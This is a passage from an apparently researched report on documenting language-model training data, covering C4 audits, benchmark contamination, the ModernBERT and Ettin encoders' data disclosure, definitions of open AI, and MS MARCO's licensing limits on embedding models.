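Dodge and colleagues left the study of personal information in C4 to later work. Elazar and colleagues studied it using counting and search tools, which they used to run 16 analyses on ten corpora. They looked for duplicates by computing a short code, or hash, from each document's text and checking which codes recurred. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. C4 had no exact duplicates, so Google's rule had worked in that respect.

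A plot of C4's documents by length showed that some exact lengths were suspiciously common. Many of these documents came from templates. One phone directory site, for example, had a page for each number, with nearly identical text on each. Others were lists of shuffled keywords, probably written to attract search engines, or snippets of JavaScript that the rules for removing code had missed. The Allen Institute used this kind of finding to fix errors in deduplication while building Dolma.

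Elazar and colleagues wrote patterns to search for personal information, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to gauge how many were real. They estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses, 19.7 million phone numbers and 796,000 IP addresses.

The phone number count may be unreliable. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested the same patterns on the Pile, a corpus with a lot of code and mathematics, and found that almost none of the matches were real phone numbers. With stricter patterns, they estimated that the Pile contains about 307,000 North American numbers, where Elazar and colleagues had estimated 38 million. The two teams' estimates for email addresses, 12.6 million and 19.8 million, are much closer. C4 has less code, and 92% of its phone matches passed the earlier hand check, so its count may be more accurate,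 but someone should repeat the check.

Subramani and colleagues also gave decoders the text that came before 483 real personal details in the Pile. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of those details exactly. The result doesn't apply directly to encoders.

Searching a corpus for test questions now takes far fewer computing resources. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of web text searchable in 50 days on one large computer. Their index takes up less than half the space of the text and returns counts in seconds. They cut test items into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces were in the corpus.

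| Test | DCLM | First Common Crawl snapshot of 2025 | Next snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

Weller and colleagues trained their encoders partly on DCLM, so these figures matter for encoders too. The SQuAD figure is probably the least serious, although it sounds the worst, because Xu and colleagues searched for the passages in reading tests rather than the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. The exam questions are more troubling, since 82.6% of all dirty items in DCLM had the question and the correct answer together.

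All of these searches look for matching strings of text, so they miss reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used an embedding model to find training items close in meaning to test items, then had a decoder judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, including a 1% sample of its pretraining corpus. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of the problems in another. None of the published decontamination methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents on its own. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of a logic test in data for a later training stage, which the Olmo team has since corrected.

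Exact matching is still useful, since it would have caught the logic puzzles. But a low count from an exact search, including Dodge and colleagues' counts for C4, is only a minimum. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a new family of open models, reports that the training data was scanned for matching runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that this scan would miss paraphrased or translated questions.

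Most of this work is on English. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) extends it to Chinese by studying tokens instead of documents. Token vocabularies are built from frequent strings, so a phrase that spammers have repeated millions of times can become its own token. The released dataset contains 630,684 such tokens, each with a category and the search results that support it.

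### Can anyone describe a corpus this large?

Elazar and colleagues complain that developers usually introduce corpora like C4 with "only a description of how they were made". The usual defense is that nobody can describe billions of pages individually, so describing the process is the best anyone can do.

C4 is a good test of the complaint because its process was described so well. A careful reader of Google's rules might have guessed that the blocklist would delete some medical pages. But no one could have worked out from them that it would remove 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English, or that patents would be the largest source. The same rules can also produce a rather different corpus when applied a month later, because the input changes. SQuAD passages were about twelve times as common in the second Common Crawl snapshot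 of 2025 as in the first.

A dataset's contents also affect how well a model works. Raffel and colleagues trained one version of their model on 20 gigabytes of Wikipedia and BookCorpus, and it scored 73.24 on SuperGLUE, compared with 71.36 for the version trained on C4's 745 gigabytes. Almost the whole difference came from one reading test that draws heavily on fiction, where the first version scored 50.93 and the C4 version 25.78. Someone choosing between the two models would want to know that one was trained on novels, and a list of cleaning rules doesn't contain that information.

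The defense is true but limited, because it assumes that describing a corpus means describing every page. Dodge and colleagues instead counted web addresses by computer, sampled between 100,000 and a million documents for particular questions, and read a few dozen by hand. Software can even label each page individually. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, sorts documents by type and content quality, with a label for those that are hard to classify.

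Examining the text still can't establish some things, such as whether the writers consented. The dialect figures depend on a model of tweets, and the phone numbers show how wrong an automatic count can be when nobody checks it on that corpus. Auditors also find only what they think to look for. These are reasons to publish the text, or at least a way to search it, so that other people can ask different questions.

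The audit also depends on the description of the process. Dodge and colleagues could study the deleted documents and calculate removal rates by dialect only because Google had released its scripts, which let them rerun the pipeline without the blocklist.

Five years later, developers still document the process better than the contents. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 general-purpose language models against 24 criteria about pretraining. Fourteen of the models came from open projects that release their code and data or explain how to reproduce them. All 14 met the three criteria on how the data was processed, but only three of them met the one on which subject areas the data covers. None of the 41 met the criterion on overlap with test sets, though it is strict and gave no credit to some developers who had checked a few test sets for overlap.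 Size is the easiest thing to count, and 37 of the 41 met the criterion on the size of their data.

### Pretraining data as an archive

Archivists have long dealt with collections too large to describe item by item. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares the makers of training corpora to archivists, who decide which records are worth keeping (appraisal) and which enter the collection (selection). These decisions limit what later historians can write. Archivists use the term "silences" for the people and events that a collection leaves out, by accident or on purpose.

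On this view, filtering a corpus means judging whose writing matters, even if an engineer thinks of it as cleaning. Desai and colleagues' examples include C4's blocklist and the common practice of keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia or other text that developers already consider good. They cite research showing that the second kind of filter tends to reject writing by people from poorer, less educated and more rural areas. They object that a few people make these choices and seldom explain them, but they do not argue that developers should keep everything. They accept that releasing a corpus full of abuse can also do harm, by preserving the abuse and giving it some authority.

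Datasheets and data statements already cover filtering, but Desai and colleagues would go further. They want a record of what the creators excluded and how they decided, along with finding aids, the guides that archives provide to help readers locate material and see its original context. They would also like the people a filter affects to help set its criteria. They want the same records from Common Crawl because it makes its own selection before any developer's filter runs.

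For C4, the blocklist entry would then be much longer. Raffel and colleagues explain only that offensive language was unlikely to help with their tasks. A fuller entry would include the list's origin in a search engine's suggestions, the fact that the team hadn't tested it separately, and the kinds of documents it deleted. Google could have written all of this in 2019, at little cost compared with training the model.

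Consultation is harder. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that it can place more unpaid work on marginalized groups, and that a corpus built entirely by communities may be impractical at this size. They suggest asking people for criteria that software could then apply. They don't report testing this, so we can't say whether such a filter would remove less African American English than the blocklist did, or whether the people consulted would agree.

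The request to Common Crawl may be the most important one. Only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African American English, according to Dodge and colleagues' dialect model. The removal rates imply that the share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist, so most of the scarcity was already present in the English pages that reached it. The language detector and the rules on lines and pages may have caused part of this scarcity, and the tweet-based dialect model may have missed some of this writing. The rest would depend on who publishes on the web and which pages Common Crawl copies, neither of which is recorded in Google's scripts.

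## ModernBERT and Ettin: an undisclosed training mixture and an open replacement

In December 2024 Answer.AI, a research lab, and LightOn, a French AI company, released an encoder called ModernBERT as a replacement for BERT. They described its training data in two sentences, whereas C4's creators published every rule they used to clean it. Answer.AI and LightOn released the model and its training code, but not the text. Seven months later a group from Johns Hopkins University and LightOn released Ettin, a set of encoders built in nearly the same way from text that anyone can download.

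### What ModernBERT's developers disclosed

Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, present two encoders, with 149 million and 395 million parameters. They trained each on 2 trillion tokens, mostly in English, and describe the sources only as including "web documents, code, and scientific literature". They say they followed common modern mixtures and chose the final one through ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time and compare the results. They refer readers to an appendix for the architecture ablations but not for the data ablations.

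Warner and colleagues do not name the sources of ModernBERT's training data or give their proportions, whereas Devlin and colleagues named BERT's two sources and gave a word count for each.

The release post, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), adds that most of the 2 trillion tokens are unique, whereas earlier encoders typically repeated the same text 20 to 40 times. The team did not disclose its training mixture, but it credits the data for part of the model's performance, listing it among the three main ways it modernized BERT and arguing that older encoders had fallen behind because their text was too uniform. Some results support this. The larger ModernBERT scored 83.9 on a test of finding answers to programming questions, while the next best encoder of its size scored 68.1. Warner and colleagues had expected ModernBERT to lead on this test because it was the only model in the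 comparison with code in its training mixture.

The model card, titled *ModernBERT*, lists the training data as "2 trillion tokens of English text and code" and refers readers to the paper for more details. The developers recommend the model for search and classification, especially with long documents, and for finding code. They warn that it may do worse in languages other than English, run slowly on very long texts and reflect biases in its data, and they ask users to verify critical or sensitive outputs. They don't list any uses as out of scope. The Apache 2.0 license covers the architecture, the weights (the model's learned parameters) and the training code.

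In the paper's main text, the release post and the card, Warner and colleagues give no reason for withholding the data. Copyright risk is a plausible reason, and they may also have used text they had no right to pass on, but both are guesses. In *Dataset*, a thread on the model's page, the user hakim1510 quoted the two sentences and asked whether the team had released the data or described its sources anywhere. The thread shows no reply. Even so, in September 2026 Hugging Face's record for the smaller model, *ModernBERT base*, showed 4.7 million downloads. The record had a license tag but no dataset tag, and nobody had changed the files since January 2025.

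The ModernBERT team did release checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. This followed the example of Pythia, a set of decoders whose developers had also released their data. Anyone can continue training from a ModernBERT checkpoint on their own text, as BioClinical ModernBERT later did with medical text. But they can't find out what text the model was already trained on, or whether it included the test they plan to use.

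### Rebuilding the mixture from open data

To compare encoders with decoders, Weller and colleagues started from ModernBERT's recipe because ModernBERT was the strongest encoder available. They couldn't release its data, so they assembled a new mixture from public corpora. They named the models Ettin, after a two-headed giant in Norse myth, because each encoder has a matching decoder.

Ettin's team had more information than the two sentences provide. Orion Weller, a member of the team, had led the selection and processing of ModernBERT's data, according to the contribution statement in ModernBERT's paper, and Antoine Chaffin co-authored both papers. An outside team would have had to guess more. Outsiders still can't tell how closely the two mixtures resemble each other.

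Weller and colleagues trained Ettin in three phases. The first uses 1.7 trillion tokens from a broad range of sources. The second uses 250 billion tokens. For this phase, they dropped the noisiest sources, switched to a more strictly filtered version of the web text, and lengthened the passages to as many as 8,000 tokens so the model would learn to handle long documents. The third uses 50 billion tokens, with a larger share of books, Wikipedia and textbooks. The table gives the size of each source in billions of tokens.

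| Kind | Source | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | DCLM | 837.2 | 175.5 (filtered) | 26.0 (filtered) |
| Web crawl | Common Crawl "head" pages | 356.6 | – | – |
| News | CC News | 7.3 | – | – |
| Code | StarCoder | 263.9 | 38.4 | – |
| Code | Code repositories | – | – | 20.2 |
| Mathematics | Open-Web-Math | 12.7 | – | – |
| Mathematics | Algebraic StackExchange | 12.6 | – | – |
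| Mathematics | Dolmino math | – | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Science | peS2o papers | 57.3 | 8.3 | – |
| Science | arXiv preprints | 28.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Social | Reddit | 80.3 | 6.2 | – |
| Social | StackExchange | 19.6 | 2.7 (filtered) | 4.0 (filtered) |
| Reference | Dolma books | 5.3 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| Reference | Wikipedia | 7.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Reference | Textbooks | – | – | 0.5 |
| Instructions | Tulu Flan | 16.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
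| Total | | 1,704.7 | 249.3 | 76.3 |

Web crawl and news make up about 70% of the first phase, and code another 15%. Books, Wikipedia and textbooks rise from under 1% in the first phase to 18% in the third. The totals differ slightly from the amounts used in training because the team sampled or repeated the data to reach its targets.

Ettin's documentation is inconsistent about the third training phase. The paper gives 50 billion tokens, but the model card, *Ettin*, by JHU CLSP (the Johns Hopkins group's name on Hugging Face), gives 100 billion. The dataset page, *Ettin Decay Phase Data*, lists a total of 81.6 billion, though its rows add up to 76.3 billion. That page also lists the share of tokens the encoder predicts in this phase as 5%, while the paper gives 15%. These discrepancies are minor, and anyone can settle the token count by downloading the files. Nobody outside Warner and colleagues'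 team could have caught a similar error about ModernBERT, because its training mixture is undisclosed.

Weller and colleagues also published the order of the training data, with a checkpoint every 8.5 billion tokens. If an encoder learns a fact or a bias between two checkpoints, a researcher can look up what it was trained on in between.

### What the scores show

| Test | ModernBERT base | Ettin base | ModernBERT large | Ettin large |
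|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average (language understanding) | 88.4 | 88.9 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| SST-2, part of GLUE (positive or negative reviews) | 96.0 | 95.8 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| MTEB average (embedding tasks) | 54.0 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| MTEB retrieval (search) | 43.9 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 48.4 |
| CodeSearchNet (finding code) | 75.9 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 80.7 |
| MLDR (search in long documents) | 30.4 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 36.2 |

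Ettin matches or beats ModernBERT on nearly every task and size. Hugging Face's release post, *Ettin Suite* (2025), slightly overstates this by putting Ettin ahead on all tasks and at all sizes, as the rows for SST-2 and the MTEB average show. If private data had given ModernBERT an advantage, we'd expect Ettin to trail, and it doesn't.

It's harder to say that open data made Ettin better, because Weller and colleagues also changed other things, including the share of tokens the encoder had to predict in the last phase and the schedule for lowering the learning rate toward the end of training. They also had newer public data. They adopted the filtered web text partway through the project, after the Allen Institute described it in its Olmo 2 paper, and found that unfiltered text gave worse results. The half-point gap on GLUE is also small.

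GLUE may not be very sensitive to differences in training data, so two encoders could score alike after training on quite different text. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of two encoder designs trained on the same French corpus. Better-filtered text made training faster but barely raised the final scores, possibly because the tests are too easy to reveal differences between good models.

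ModernBERT's best-known result is that its base model was the first of its size to beat Microsoft's 2021 encoder, DeBERTaV3, on the English benchmark GLUE, by 88.4 to 88.1. But in the French study, where both designs were trained on the same French data, ModernBERT's did not beat DeBERTaV3's. The English result may therefore owe more to ModernBERT's training text than to its architecture. This isn't conclusive, because French tests differ from English ones, but nobody can repeat the experiment in English with ModernBERT's original training mixture.

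Openness may also have drawbacks that don't appear in the table. Developers who publish a corpus have to leave out text that they could have used without disclosing it. For this reason, the Allen Institute excluded from Dolma Books3, a collection of books at the center of copyright lawsuits. Dolma's books come from Project Gutenberg, which offers works whose American copyright has expired, mostly from before 1927. Raffel and colleagues found that training on recent novels helped their model a great deal on one reading test, so an encoder like Ettin might do worse on modern fiction, which none of the tests above would show.

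### Filling in the card for both models

Suppose an archive choosing between the two base models asks for the training-data section of a model card for each. Each line of the form below is based on a question in Gebru and colleagues' datasheet. The answers for Ettin come from its paper and the records of its source corpora.

| Line | Ettin | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2 trillion tokens in three phases | 2 trillion tokens in three phases |
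| Language | English, and code | Primarily English, and code |
| Kinds of text | Web pages, news, code, mathematics, science, forums, reference works, instructions | Web documents, code, scientific literature, possibly others |
| Named sources | DCLM, Dolma 1.7, Dolmino | *blank* |
| Share of each source | In phase 1, DCLM 49.1%, Common Crawl "head" 20.9%, StarCoder 15.5% and so on | *blank* |
| Dates of the text | Known for some sources, e.g. Reddit posts from 2005 to 2023 | *blank* |
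| Filtering | In the DCLM and Dolma records | *blank* |
| Personal details | Dolma's makers removed three kinds; DCLM may contain sensitive material | *blank* |
| Terms of the sources | Mixed, e.g. CC-BY-4.0 for DCLM and Reddit's own terms for its posts | *blank* |
| Overlap with test sets | Anyone can search for it | *blank* |
| Access to the data | Free download, in training order | Not released |

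Seven of the eleven lines for ModernBERT are blank. Warner and colleagues don't give even rough proportions of web text, code and scientific text, so they disclose less than Mitchell and colleagues ask for when data are proprietary.

How much the missing disclosure matters depends on the reader. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, distinguishes four levels of data disclosure by who benefits from them. A list of sources mainly helps people assess rights, while the exact mixture mainly helps with theoretical evaluation. An archive that only wants good search results could test both models on its own documents without knowing what they were trained on, but its lawyer would have no list of sources to assess for ModernBERT.

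The information in Ettin's column comes from a paper and the records of two other corpora. JHU CLSP's model card for Ettin has much less. It briefly names DCLM, Dolma 1.7, scientific papers and code, gives the sizes of the three training phases, and links to the data. It has no limitations section, whereas ModernBERT's card has one, so someone who read only the two cards would find more warnings about ModernBERT, whose data nobody can inspect.

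### Following the Reddit posts back to Dolma

Reddit posts made up 4.7% of the tokens in Ettin's first training phase. Weller and colleagues took them from the Allen Institute's Dolma dataset, so a user has to consult the institute's records to learn how the posts got there.

The *Dolma* paper documents the collection of the Reddit posts well. The institute obtained 378 million posts, written between December 2005 and March 2023, from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. The curators dropped comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than three net votes. They also excluded posts that the writer had deleted or a moderator had removed, and everything from 26,123 forums that were banned or sexual. A user can therefore infer that Ettin learned from long comments that other Reddit users liked.

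The curators searched for personal data in the form of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They masked these details on ordinary web pages that had five or fewer and discarded pages with more, but they deleted any Reddit post that contained even one. They considered more sophisticated detection software too slow for a corpus of this size. Their search doesn't cover names, home addresses or illnesses, so a post describing a diagnosis would normally stay in the corpus.

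The answers on consent are weaker. The institute asked nobody for consent, though it did put its plans to an ethics committee with some outside members, according to the first *Dolma* datasheet, from August 2023. That datasheet predates the Reddit data, and nobody can learn from web server logs that their posts were taken from an archive. People can ask the institute to remove their text from Dolma, but this won't remove it from the copy that Ettin's developers distribute.

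The curators say that Pushshift stopped distributing the posts after Reddit changed the terms for its API, which software uses to collect posts. They say the posts remain subject to the terms in force in March 2023 but don't explain what those terms allowed. The institute released Dolma as a whole under ODC-By, which requires credit, and JHU CLSP released Ettin under MIT, which allows almost any use. Neither license can grant rights that belong to the people who wrote the posts.

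The data for Ettin's third phase has a similar problem. It also has an MIT license, but it includes Wikipedia articles, whose CC BY-SA license requires people who share adapted versions to keep the same license. JHU CLSP may have meant the MIT license to cover only its own work in packaging the files, but there is no explanation of this on the data's page.

The institute's answers about suitable uses have changed. It first released Dolma under its own ImpACT license, which restricted certain uses and required anyone who built on the corpus to publish a report on the likely impact. In the first datasheet, the curators responded to a question about whether the corpus complied with European data protection law by listing precautions, without answering yes or no. One precaution was the license's ban on discriminatory uses, which disappeared when the institute switched to ODC-By. In the later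 datasheet, the only unsuitable use they describe is reading Dolma as a substitute for the original sources, and they refer users to the license for any restrictions. Neither answer would help someone deciding whether to screen job applicants with an encoder trained on Dolma.

In the first datasheet the curators also reported no known errors in the corpus of five billion documents, apart from some data that network failures might have lost. But by the time they published the paper, they had found six entire test datasets in Dolma, including a diagnostic set from GLUE, and large parts of several others. Many of the copies came from GitHub, where people had posted the tests alongside their code. Ettin's code comes from StarCoder, whose makers drew on the same collection of GitHub files, so it may well contain copies too. The diagnostic set doesn't count toward the GLUE averages above, but it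 would be worth searching Ettin's data for the sets that do. ModernBERT's developers also trained on code, but only they can search their data.

How much of Ettin do these records cover? The later datasheet describes Dolma 1.6, and Ettin's developers used sources from version 1.7. Matching the sources by name gives this rough division of the first phase:

- DCLM, with its own datasheet: 837.2 billion tokens, or 49%
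- sources in the Dolma 1.6 datasheet (Common Crawl, Reddit, peS2o, books and Wikipedia): 506.8 billion tokens, or 30%
- everything else, mostly code: 360.7 billion tokens, or 21%

For the last fifth, a user has to look for the records of each source separately.

Dolma may also be less suitable for encoders, because the institute made it to train decoders. When it chose a filter for toxic text, for example, it tested the options by training small decoders on the results. A strict setting, which removed about a third of the text, gave better scores than a lenient one, which removed about 6%. The institute chose the lenient setting because it needed enough text to reach its target of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. It had no evidence about encoders, and the developer of a content-moderation system based on Ettin might have preferred to keep even more of the toxic text so that the encoder would learn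 to recognize it.

Ettin's users can therefore rely on Dolma's records to learn where the text came from and what the curators did to it, but the records are much less useful for deciding whether anyone had permission to use it.

### Does "open" require the data?

Warner and colleagues call ModernBERT an "open family" of models, and Weller and colleagues use "open-data" to distinguish Ettin from it. Definitions of an open model differ on whether the developer must release the training data or only describe it.

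The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to release the data. They must account for all of it, including any text they can't share, and explain where to get the parts that are public or for sale.

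In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, one participant defended this approach by arguing that people adapt finished models or train new ones that perform better. This participant expected that nobody would retrain a model just to reproduce it, the way the Debian project rebuilds software packages from source code. Another participant accepted the Initiative's goals but thought the most viable definition would require the data.

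Ettin partly supports the first view, since Weller and colleagues built a better model instead of reproducing the old one. But retraining is only one reason to want the data. Dodge and colleagues, for example, needed C4's text to find out which dialects its blocklist removed.

Privacy is the main argument on the other side. A participant in another thread, *On the current definition of Open Source AI*, pointed to Minerva, a series of models trained on corpora derived from Common Crawl. The makers of one of these corpora warn that it may contain personal and sensitive information, which could prevent a developer from republishing it. Releasing data also doesn't guarantee that people can find the right data later. In the first thread, someone complained that links go stale and that the model card for one of the Allen Institute's models refers to Dolma's documentation without specifying a version.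 Ettin's developers avoided both problems by hosting their own copy of the data and naming the version.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and corpora, uses a stricter standard. *The Common Pile v0.1*, its announcement of a corpus of openly licensed text, defines "open" to mean that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute the material for any purpose. Ettin's data is open in the sense that people can download it, but it would not meet this standard, because much of it consists of web pages and forum posts whose writers never granted such permission.

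A developer can describe training data in detail without releasing all of it. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) present Soofi S, a German decoder trained on about 27 trillion tokens, which they count among "fully open" models. For each source, they report a public identifier, the number of tokens, how often they repeated it and its share of the training phase. They also list sources that they considered but left out, and promise to release the materials they used to build the corpus where licenses permit. But some of the text came under commercial licenses, for which they provide only aggregate statistics and the text's exact place in the mixture.

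Soofi S would probably meet the Initiative's definition if the descriptions of the commercial sources are detailed enough. It would not meet any definition that requires all the data, and ModernBERT would meet neither definition.

A strict requirement to release data could also give developers who want the label a reason to scrape text instead of buying it. Soofi S would be disqualified because its corpus includes commercially licensed text, which is presumably the part whose rights holders agreed to terms and got paid. Ettin would qualify even though its data includes 80 billion tokens of Reddit posts, and nobody asked the writers for permission.

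A description is still not as good as the text. Outsiders can't determine from Droste and colleagues' descriptions of their commercial sources whether those sources contain test questions or someone's phone number. If the license allowed it, a developer in their position could use tools like those Elazar and colleagues built to let outsiders run searches and counts on the licensed text without giving them copies. Warner and colleagues could do the same for ModernBERT. It would be even easier for them to publish a list of its sources, which would fill in the first of the seven blank lines.

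## Granite and NV-Embed: how training data licenses limit search models

ModernBERT's developers recommend it for search, but a newly pretrained encoder needs further training to do this well, usually on questions paired with passages that answer them. These pairs come from other datasets with their own terms, so a permissive license on the original encoder doesn't settle what a company may do with the finished search model. One of the most widely used sets of pairs, Microsoft's MS MARCO, is for noncommercial research only. NVIDIA avoided the problem by forbidding commercial use of NV-Embed, and IBM left MS MARCO out of Granite's training data. Other developers trained on MS MARCO and still released their models under permissive licenses.

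### From encoder to embedding model

An embedding model turns each text into a single vector. A search system computes vectors for every passage in advance and for the user's question when it arrives, then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. The developer therefore has to train the model to put a question near its answer, even when the two have few words in common.

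NVIDIA's model card for the embedding model *NV-Embed-v2* includes an example with the question "how to become a radiology technician in michigan?" The matching passage lists the steps as a high school diploma, an associate degree, and then a license. Another passage explains whether wrestlers may use judo throws. The model gives the question a similarity of 0.86 to the radiology passage and 0.01 to the judo passage.

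Developers get this result with contrastive training, which penalizes the model when a wrong passage is too close to the question. In its simplest form, the penalty for one question is

penalty = −log [ e^(s⁺) ÷ ( e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the right passage, and the sum runs over the scores s⁻ of the wrong ones. Each score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by a constant called the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and an untrained model gives the right passage a cosine of 0.6 and a single wrong passage a cosine of 0.5. The scores are 6 and 5, and the penalty is about 0.31. With cosines of 0.86 and 0.01, the penalty falls to about 0.0002.

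The developer can get most of the wrong passages without extra work by using the answers to other questions in the same batch. Wrong passages that are harder to tell from the right one take more work to find. In *Granite Embedding Models* (2025), IBM describes ranking passages with a small existing model, picking wrong answers from the top 100, and discarding any that were too similar to the right passage, since they might also answer the question.

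Training on pairs greatly improves search scores. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) gives the scores of IBM's larger multilingual model after each training stage. Contrastive training on pairs raised its score on a set of search tests from 45.0 to 55.8, and the later stages, which also used pairs, raised it to 65.2.

### MS MARCO and its terms

Developers can easily collect rough training pairs by matching the titles of web pages with their text. Real user questions with checked answers are harder to find, and few companies besides search engine operators have them in bulk. *MS MARCO* (2016) describes 1,010,916 anonymized questions from Microsoft's Bing search logs, with answers written by people. The dataset also has 8,841,823 passages, which Microsoft extracted from about 3.6 million web documents.

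On the dataset's home page, Microsoft sets out the terms in a short paragraph. The important parts are these:

- The datasets are "intended for non-commercial research purposes only".
- Microsoft provides them "without extending any license or other intellectual property rights".
- Using the data carries risks because "we may not own the underlying rights in the documents".
- If a user violates the terms, "your rights to use the dataset will end automatically".
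- Anyone with questions about using "the dataset or any research outputs in your products or services" should get an independent legal review.

The copy of the terms on GitHub adds that anyone who uses the data is "automatically agreeing to abide by these terms and conditions". The same page has a Creative Commons license that allows commercial use, but it covers Microsoft's documentation and other content in the repository. Someone who looked only at the license file could easily think it allows commercial use of the data.

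The terms clearly rule out some uses of the dataset but are much less clear about models trained on it. "Research outputs" presumably includes a trained model, but Microsoft neither permits nor forbids putting one in a product, and tells people to ask a lawyer.

### NVIDIA's two kinds of model

NV-Embed-v2 ranked first on a leading embedding benchmark in August 2024. It is built on a decoder, Mistral-7B, but NVIDIA trained it on text pairs, much as developers train encoders. On the model card, NVIDIA says not to use the model commercially and directs businesses to its NeMo Retriever models. NVIDIA names the decoder on the card but doesn't list the training datasets or explain the restriction.

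Sanchez and Dehnad (2026), in *The Commercial Tax*, found an explanation in a discussion thread on NV-Embed's model page. In May 2025, an account marked as belonging to NVIDIA's organization wrote that the company had "employed the noncommercial datasets for training" and so couldn't declare the model commercial. The comment didn't name the datasets, but Sanchez and Dehnad identified MS MARCO from the training mixture in the model's paper, *NV-Embed* (2024).

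Their inference is a good one, because NVIDIA says in its documentation for a commercial model, *nv-embedqa-mistral-7b-v2*, that MS MARCO "restricts commercial licensing". The company says it built a replacement from public question-answering datasets whose licenses all allow commercial use. NVIDIA therefore has at least two embedding models from the Mistral 7B family, with different training pairs and different permissions.

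NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2, another commercial model, also mentions avoiding MS MARCO, but it gives the collection method as "Hybrid: Automated, Undisclosed". Knowing that one problematic dataset was excluded is useful, but it doesn't tell a buyer which datasets were used.

Even when a model card states a restriction clearly, systems built on the model may not mention it. Sanchez and Dehnad searched the papers and linked code repositories of three search systems that depend on NV-Embed-v2 for their best published results, using words such as "license" and "commercial". None of the three mentioned the noncommercial restriction. The sample was small and chosen by following citations, so it can't show how common the omission is in the field, but a company copying one of these systems could use a noncommercial model without knowing it.

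### Leaving MS MARCO out, or using it anyway

IBM released its first Granite embedding models, which are encoders, under Apache 2.0. *Granite Embedding Models* presents them as an alternative to the many competing encoders trained on data with noncommercial licenses. IBM left out MS MARCO because it is "designed for research purposes only rather than commercial use". In its place, IBM used checked questions and answers from other public datasets, such as Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA; rough pairs from sites such as Wikipedia and StackExchange; its own technical documents; and synthetic questions written by decoders. IBM also excluded MS MARCO from the training data for its 2026 multilingual models, again citing the dataset's noncommercial license.

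Other developers trained on MS MARCO and chose a permissive license. For example, E5, by researchers at Microsoft, and BGE-M3, by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are both available under the MIT license. BGE-M3 is the stronger precedent, because Microsoft can presumably give its own researchers permission to use its dataset.

In *Regarding commercial use of this model*, a thread on an E5 model's page, MinoTetsuya pointed out that MS MARCO was in the training data and asked whether a commercial service would violate the license. The thread shows no answer. The model's MIT license allows such a service, but it is unclear whether the developers had the right to grant that license for a model trained on MS MARCO.

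Sanchez and Dehnad's audit has the same gap. They class a model as commercially usable if its own license allows commercial use. BGE-M3, which had 35.6 million downloads in a month, meets that test. For NVIDIA's commercial models, they also note that the training data excludes MS MARCO, but they don't apply that check to BGE-M3. Their results therefore show which models developers have offered for commercial use, but a cautious lawyer might also want to check the training data licenses.

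### What it costs to avoid restricted data

The evidence suggests that training without MS MARCO, as IBM chose to do, no longer makes search results much worse.

Sanchez and Dehnad tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions that each require several passages to answer. For example, to identify the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of *Scanderbeg*, the search has to find passages connecting the opera to Vivaldi, Vivaldi to Venice, and Venice to the Rialto. The researchers measured what share of the necessary passages appeared in the first five results.

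| Model | Terms | Share found in first five results |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B (NVIDIA) | Commercial use allowed | 69.79% |
| NV-Embed-v2 (NVIDIA) | Noncommercial only | 69.55% |
| Gemini embedding-001 (Google) | Paid service | 67.24% |
| BGE-M3 | MIT | 54.93% |

Until NVIDIA released Nemotron-3-Embed-8B in July 2026, the best commercial option trailed NV-Embed-v2 by 2.31 percentage points. NVIDIA trained the new model without MS MARCO, and its score differs from NV-Embed-v2's by 0.24 points, well within the margin of error. IBM's smaller multilingual model from 2026 also performed well, scoring 60.3 on a set of search tests, compared with 50.9 for an E5 model of almost the same size.

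The two comparisons show that a developer can now leave out MS MARCO and still match or beat prominent models trained on it. They don't isolate the effect of the data, because the newer models also have better designs and different starting points, and BGE-M3 is far smaller than the NVIDIA models in the table.

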